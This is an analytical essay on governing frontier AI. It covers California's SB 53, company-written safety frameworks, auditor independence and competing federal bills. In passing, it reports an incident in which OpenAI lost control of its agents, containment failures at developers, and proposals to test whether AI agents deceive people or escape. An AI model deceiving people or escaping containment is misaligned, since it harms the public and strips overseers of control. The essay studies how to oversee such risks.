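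Part of his case accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while it broke its own internal policies. Another company could reduce its exposure to such a claim by saying less, so lawsuits over public statements may make promises even vaguer. The nuisance claim is more useful because it concerns the danger itself, and a company can't escape it by promising nothing. If the courts accept it, California will have something like the underlying duty that SB 53 lacks.

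Other states have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight attorneys general who filed separate but coordinated complaints that shared long passages in October. Those suits mostly concern harm to people who used ChatGPT. They are good evidence that officials will sue AI companies without a framework to enforce. But each suit followed an alleged harm, and frameworks are supposed to prevent disasters that a court could not remedy.

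### The company defines both the danger and the test

An AI developer has more freedom than the German banks had with their risk models. It chooses which dangerous ability to test for, sets the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result. It can get the answer it prefers by resolving each doubtful point in its own favour, without falsifying anything.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on a test. OpenAI's defence held only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

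Anthropic's reports on AI that speeds up AI research are a better-documented case, because METR reviewed them with access to unpublished material. The first report, from February 2026, argued that the models it covered posed little risk from such acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized the argument for drawing on a survey, because METR's earlier research had found that similar surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers. It also criticized the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully replacing researchers.

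By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the technology blog ai.rud.is, detected less confidence behind that rating, because the models had saturated the best task-based tests. Once models score near the maximum on a test, their scores can't show whether one is slightly better than another or far better.

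METR's November review concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration, though METR still considered the risk of catastrophe low. The measured acceleration determines when Anthropic's strictest plans for automated research apply, so an underestimate postpones them.

That doesn't establish bad faith. Acceleration is hard to measure, and Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to find the problem. A company determined to hide its weaknesses would not have set up this review process. METR (2026) describes how outside review can improve a report before it is final. METR published one review of the February report as it stood in April and another that took account of Anthropic's planned changes.

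Incident counts are just as open to a company's judgement, and they depend on which incidents it notices and which it chooses to publish. According to the California complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, about a third of those it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

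SB 53 did not fill this gap. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the act. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. When the broadcaster KQED covered the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED cautioned that the other developers' silence did not necessarily mean they had had no failures.

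The best reply is that companies sometimes disclose much more than the law requires. Anthropic's 186-page August report contained an embarrassing discovery. From May 2025 to April 2026, the automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not cover some of its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious finding in the report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because this one revealed so much that Anthropic "did not have to disclose", provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

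Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this gap, but it lasted eleven months, including more than three months after SB 53 took effect. Whether it broke the law depends on what Anthropic's Californian framework promised about contractors. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have checked whether the filters were running, which is much easier than determining whether a model could help a terrorist. Outsiders can verify safeguards like this one even while experts disagree about how to measure the danger.

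### Current practice may become the most that anyone asks for

Making existing practice compulsory, as SB 53 did, is a quick way to pass a law, because companies can't claim that what they already do is impossible. But later legislators may copy the law instead of requiring more, and companies can argue against stricter rules by saying they already comply.

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53. According to ARI, Newsom said that the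 bill "does a little, not enough".

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In 2025, ARI argued that this version was a better basis for a federal law than SB 53. New York later replaced it with a version modelled on California's law.

At the federal level, the White House accord has no legal force. Görgen (2026) concludes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that signing it turned self-regulation from a bet by companies into state policy.

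How much this matters depends on how good current practice is. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so a law that required every developer to adopt those practices would get about halfway to what SaferAI considers good risk management.

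The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. But some of the gaps SaferAI found in almost every framework were basic, such as the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and copying the best of the existing frameworks can't fill them.

But the prediction that nobody will ask for more has already proved wrong. Illinois added audits to California's model within a year. Some of the companies also want more. In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Pielemeier and colleagues report that OpenAI also wants every state law to require independent audits, and that Anthropic has proposed a federal agency with the power to block dangerous models.

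Companies risk little by making requests like these until a legislature drafts the details, and they disagree with one another. Meta rejects any review before release and argues that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. This disagreement helps legislators, because if one large developer says that audits are practical, its competitors will find it harder to call them impossible. The greater danger is that legislators keep adding ways to check a company's promises without ever deciding what those promises must include.

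### The rules may suit the largest companies

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, argues on behalf of smaller competitors. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them. Gomez calls those companies a cartel and accuses them of using fear to get competition rules relaxed so they can dictate terms to everyone else. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported the same objection.

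Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gave three rating agencies official status because it needed bond ratings for its capital rules. It did not publish criteria for how others could qualify, and the companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. The commission later recognised a few more agencies, but by 2000 mergers had reduced the number to three again. Those three later gave their top rating to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. In the second precedent, European car manufacturers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that modern cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers needed to control who could sell and repair them.

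The rating agencies are a good warning about AI auditors, whom developers will also choose and pay. They are a weaker comparison for the frameworks, because the commission closed a market to newcomers, whereas SB 53 lets every large developer write its own framework and doesn't require anyone to get a rival's approval. The car manufacturers are closer to what Gomez fears, because they used a reasonable point about safety to gain control over other businesses.

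Like its larger rivals, Cohere has an interest in the argument it makes. It sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and would benefit if customers came to distrust standards written by its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez relays a similar criticism of OpenAI's request for tougher rules: the costs could protect OpenAI from smaller firms.

Suppose it costs $5 million a year to write a framework, run the tests and pay an auditor. That would be less than 0.01% of revenue for a company with $68 billion a year, which is Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 1% for a company with $500 million. The larger company might gladly accept the cost if it slowed the smaller one down.

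California's legislature anticipated this. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the new disclosure duties as applying to "the largest AI companies". The final law's revenue threshold spares smaller companies most of the direct cost, so the moat argument is a weak criticism of SB 53 in its present form. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI's proposed additions applied to companies of all sizes.

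The exemption also creates a risk, because it depends on a company's revenue rather than on how dangerous its model's capabilities are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product on sale yet could train one of the world's most capable models without having to write a framework for it.

The exemption also doesn't address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. A bank that buys an AI system may insist that its supplier follow the practices of the largest developers, because that is easy to justify to the bank's regulator. Suppliers adopted GAMP for a similar reason. A small company could then be exempt from the law and still have to follow documents it had no part in writing. Those documents might require, say, a large internal review committee, when a company of 200 people could do the job better with one outside expert.

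### Experts who change employers

The people who write AI rules often move between the companies, policy institutes and government. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues lists 18 writers and advisers, six of whom had changed affiliation by the time it came out. Three had gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. Two had joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Ziosi had joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

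Someone who hopes to work for a developer may avoid recommending a rule that developers would hate, perhaps without noticing. That would make it easier for current practice to become the most that regulators require.

But under Carpenter and Moss's test, a list of job moves is only grounds for suspicion. Few people understand both frontier AI and the law, so they would change jobs often even if nobody were trying to influence anyone. Only two of the six went to AI companies. Hiring an expert after a report is finished can't change the report, although the expert's hope of being hired might influence what goes into it.

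These people's earlier writing is better evidence. Cuéllar, the contributor who went to Anthropic, co-led the 2025 report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned. That report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", cited the tobacco industry's distortion of public understanding, and called for independent checks on companies' claims. If his later advice became noticeably softer on those checks, the change would need explaining.

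## Ways to use industry expertise without handing over the rules

California lets a developer write its methods and its own limit on acceptable risk into the same document, and then enforces both. A government could instead accept the developer's methods but set the limit itself. Proposals to do this are much older than frontier AI, and governments have tried most of them in other industries.

### Companies write the rules and the state approves them

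In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company would write rules to suit its own operations. A public agency would hear from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back as too lenient. A compliance team inside the company would do most of the inspecting and would have to tell the agency whenever managers overruled the team. The agency would check the team's work, and a company that broke its approved rules would be breaking the law.

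Clark and Hadfield treat "enforced self-regulation" as another name for management-based regulation, but Braithwaite's version is stricter than SB 53. Under his version, an official could reject a capability threshold as too high before the company relied on it. That would make it harder for companies to respond to enforcement by promising less.

The United States tried something similar for security at chemical plants. From 2007, operators of high-risk plants had to write plans for keeping out attackers and thieves, and the Department of Homeland Security judged each plan against 18 performance standards. Approval was slow. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 plans.

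Far fewer AI companies would need approval, but they revise their frameworks often. Anthropic put new versions of its policy into effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. An agency that took three months to review the April version would have finished with two more versions waiting. The agency could approve minor changes automatically, but someone would have to decide which changes were minor. Anthropic's July revision, for example, narrowed a threshold by clarifying a definition.

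The closest AI equivalent is a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates it with an invented developer, Unicorn AI. Unicorn chooses its own thresholds and tests, and a regulator approves its framework if it meets minimum standards. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners then works inside the company. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before its staff start using a new model, and specialists from a national laboratory get 30 days to test it.

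In the story, the specialists get further on hacking tasks than Unicorn did and find that the model has crossed Unicorn's threshold. Unicorn halts internal use, repeats its tests and adds safeguards. Later the regulator requires a minimum method for such tests, and all developers have 60 days to update their frameworks. So one company's practice binds its competitors only after a public body has judged it.

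Unicorn is an easy case, though. Its regulator has enough specialists, its threshold was sensible to begin with, and Unicorn gives way within weeks. The dispute also "never becomes public", so outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had held firm or given in.

### Public interest groups with full access

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite addressed this secrecy in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They wanted regulators and companies to cooperate, but recognised that cooperation makes capture easier. They proposed giving a public interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a seat in the negotiations, and the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. Groups would compete for this role. A company that had won over the agency would also have to win over the group and any rival hoping to replace it.

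Workplace safety law in the Australian state of Victoria gives workers some of this power. Since 1985 they have been able to elect safety representatives, who can inspect the workplace and issue a notice requiring the employer to fix a hazard. An employer that disagrees can ask a government inspector to decide.

A factory worker knows the machine and could be injured by it, but an advocacy group would have to hire people who understood frontier models, probably in competition with the developers. Full access could also give the group instructions for making a pathogen or reveal weaknesses in a company's security. The law could require the group to keep such details secret, but if it had to keep everything secret, it could not warn the public. A group might also pursue its donors' priorities, or demand concessions that had little to do with safety.

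As a modest first step, an outside group could read unredacted frameworks and audit reports under a confidentiality agreement, with the right to publish its overall verdict. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed much more than this, but the public would at least hear from someone who had seen the evidence and had no product to sell.

### Fair committees, with money for outsiders

When many companies write a document together, the government can set rules for the committee. The federal rules on consensus standards already require openness, balance and a right of appeal, but they don't pay for a patients' group to send an expert to three years of meetings.

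The EU gives grants to European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. These organisations can join the technical discussions, but the national standards bodies cast the votes. Outsiders can therefore improve a draft by persuading others, but they have little recourse if that fails.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity rates, lets a consumer group claim its costs if it contributes substantially to a decision. The utility's customers ultimately pay. The contribution requirement discourages groups from filing comments just to get paid, but a small group has to finance the work first and may get nothing back.

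These rules would suit the Frontier Model Forum's reports, or whatever else comes to count as an "industry-consensus best practice" under SB 53, but they can't do much for a framework that a single company writes. California could decide to recognise only documents from committees that give outsiders a vote and publish their reasons for rejecting objections. Companies could still write other documents, but those would carry less weight with the state.

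### A public minimum

The regulator can also set the minimum itself and accept an industry document as one way to meet it. European product law and drug validation both work like this. This limits a company's power to define both the danger and how much of it is acceptable.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that governments test the most advanced models before release and build on practices emerging in industry "while retaining authority over requirements". A company that expects to influence those practices has an interest in governments building on them. This division of work is still sound, as long as the government can reject an industry practice and has the staff to know when it should.

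A minimum is of little use if it only lists the topics a document must cover. METR (2025) offers companies a free template for a safety framework, based mainly on the European code of practice and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and that the template might not fully comply with the rules. A developer could fill in every heading and still have a document that METR would not call safe. To prevent this, the minimum has to cover results, such as how well a model's safeguards must hold up against a skilled attacker with a month to break them.

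### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors address a different risk, that a company doesn't do what its document says. The companies that signed the White House accord will choose their own auditors, as companies usually do.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report a factory as meeting the limit when it did not. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

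The researchers changed several things at once, so the study doesn't show how much of the result depended on who paid the auditors. But a state could copy all of the changes. Developers would pay a fee to a public fund, and the regulator would assign an auditor to each developer and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. New York already makes large developers pay for its AI office, so collecting the money shouldn't be difficult.

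AI is much harder to measure than smoke. Brundage et al. (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' claims about safety and security. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised OpenAI's plan for a federal law because the plan's audits and severe-risk tests rely on methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. It expects building them to take years. Until then, auditors will do best with simple factual checks.

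The choice of auditor is also politically contentious. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and have long worried about AI. An evaluator can therefore be independent of every developer and still look partisan to some officials. Assigning auditors by lot from a broad list would help if there were enough qualified auditors.

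### Licensed private regulators

Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020 to create a market for regulation. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators, who would write detailed rules for achieving them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve those results.

Their example is protecting commercial drones from attacks that fool the drones' AI. Suppose the government limits how often such attacks may cause a crash. One private regulator might require tests before every software update, while another might monitor drones in flight. Drone companies would pick whichever regulator suited them, so both regulators would have a reason to find cheap methods that work. Private regulators could also pay better salaries than a public agency, which would help with the shortage of experts.

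The obvious danger is that companies pick the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield treat rating agencies and Boeing as warnings, and see more hopeful lessons in British legal services and the private certification of medical devices. But device certification has also failed badly. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of trouble. European law has since made surprise visits compulsory.

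A government that licenses private regulators therefore still needs to inspect some of the companies itself. It also needs data on how well each regulator prevents harm. Drone crashes provide this data, so a licensing authority could compare regulators' records after a year or two. It would have no such record for pandemics that an AI model helped to start until one had happened, and revoking a licence then would be too late to prevent it.

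### Expiry dates

A regulator could endorse a document for, say, two years, after which the endorsement would lapse unless the regulator published reasons for renewing it. An expiry date could have forced FDA to review its stopgap policy on electronic records, which is still in use, and PIC/S to review its manual, which still contains an outdated GAMP table.

If the endorsement lapses, companies lose an easy way to show that they comply, so they have a reason to help with the review. They gain from delay if the legal duty lapses instead. Congress put an end date on the whole chemical security programme and failed to extend it in time, so in July 2023 the department lost its power to enforce the plans it had spent years approving.

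OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them repeatedly as capabilities grow. That is a reasonable answer to people who want to wait for better evidence, but a promise to revise is easier to forget than a scheduled review. Regular reviews can also become a formality. A useful one would identify what the safeguards had failed to prevent since the last review, which would require incident reports.

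### Three federal proposals

American politicians and companies have proposed several combinations of these designs. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. The three proposals below differ most on who should set those standards.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her principles for governing frontier AI on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write the standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards. Government and outside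 experts would also test models continuously. A committee aide suggested that national security specialists test for weapons risks and private testers check whether AI agents deceive people or escape, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell has not settled the penalties.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper that circulated in November, proposes that NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies draw up a common scale of AI hazards within six months. Each level would have required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and facilities. The paper also proposes civil liability for companies that hide serious risks in military and intelligence AI. It does not say whether the examiners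 could stop a release.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, private evaluators would check developers' models and practices, and a developer could pay its evaluator if the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

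| | Cantwell's principles | November paper | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | NIST | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies | No federal body |
| Who checks the company | Government and independent testers and auditors | Federal examiners based at the company | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| What can stop a release | Failing the audit | Not specified | A court order, if Commerce proves its case |
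| Form | Principles | Outline | Bill text, under revision |

### Arguments over Anthropic's draft

Critics object most to the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft sets no standards for them and doesn't let the Commerce Department set any later. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule about fees doesn't prevent this, because an evaluator that fails a model would still get paid for that report, but the developer could hire someone else for the next one. Jack Clark co-wrote the 2020 proposal for licensed regulators before co-founding Anthropic. Anthropic's draft keeps the market from that proposal but doesn't require a licence.

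They also object to the court procedure. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the draft doesn't require weighing the harm of leaving the model available. The word "imminent" is another obstacle. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year, ten times the draft's threshold, yet a judge could reasonably find that no attack was imminent.

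Anthropic has a case for involving the courts. In June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). An official who can block a model without proving anything could use that power to punish a company for its politics. But the law can let a company challenge a block in court without requiring the government to go to court before imposing it. In September, senators negotiating a separate bill were considering a power to block unsafe models that developers could then challenge in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This would protect the company from abuse and keep a dangerous model off the market while the judge decides.

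TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, and promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than a rival House bill on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. A developer would be expected to know more than a legislator about these subjects.

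### Would heavier rules be slower and less informed?

The strongest practical objection to government standards is that officials may not be able to write good ones in time. The November paper models its scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a model would help a terrorist. Europe's standards committee has already missed its deadlines on easier subjects. If officials rush out a scale in six months, companies could spend years on the wrong tests.

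Government rules can also be less open than company frameworks. The White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Anthropic had already published its policy and every change to it.

Supporters of public standards can reply that companies face the same measurement problem and have answered it with several incompatible scales. Even a poor common scale would let examiners compare companies, and experience would show where to correct it. Resident examiners would also keep the government better informed, because they would see the tests as they happened. But the history of banking suggests that better information may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open warnings against it,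 about three times the average for similar banks, but had not made it fix its problems quickly enough.

Some opponents object less to the standards than to having fifty sets of them. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that any federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That would be a fair exchange if the federal minimum were strong, but with a weak one, Illinois would lose its audits and get little in return.

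### What has changed since

Congress had passed none of these proposals by 4 December 2026, but the debate had moved toward stricter rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer texts, none of which would override stronger state laws:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
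- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses such organisations, but no developer could release an advanced model without government approval.
- The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies and make models meet government standards. It could also limit how quickly a developer's models improve.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining a public minimum with the resident examiners described in the November paper. It also illustrates the objection about speed, since most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. The draft partly offsets the delay by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately.

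Democrats take control of Congress in January, which could make Cantwell chair of the Senate committee that would handle such a bill. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress override his veto.

### Questions to ask of an industry document

Regulators will keep relying on industry documents whichever bill passes, because any standard needs methods for meeting it. Before a regulator cites or endorses an industry document, it can ask the questions below. The answers given are for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-documented AI framework.

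| Question | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| If the document is too weak, does the company still have a legal duty to reduce the risk? | In the EU, yes. SB 53 has no such duty. |
| Who could object before it took effect? | The board and the trustees it consults. The public may first see a new version on the day it applies. |
| Does it decide how much risk other people bear? | Yes. Company leaders accept the remaining risk, in some cases with the board and trustees. |
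| Can someone the company did not choose check that it keeps its word? | Only in part. The company's trustees approve outside reviewers, and staff can report breaches under a policy against retaliation. |
| Can outsiders see what has changed? | Yes. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies. |
| Could another company use a different method? | Yes. No other developer has to follow it. |
| When must the regulator look at it again? | No date exists, because no regulator has endorsed it. |

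Given these answers, a regulator could safely cite the policy as a source of methods. It would be worth asking every developer for similar rules on reviewers' financial interests and for marked-up revisions. A regulator should not presume that a company following the policy is safe enough, because Anthropic's leaders decide what "safe enough" means and can change their minds between versions. A regulator that wants to endorse the policy should name a single version, set its own limit on the remaining risk, and let the endorsement expire after a year.
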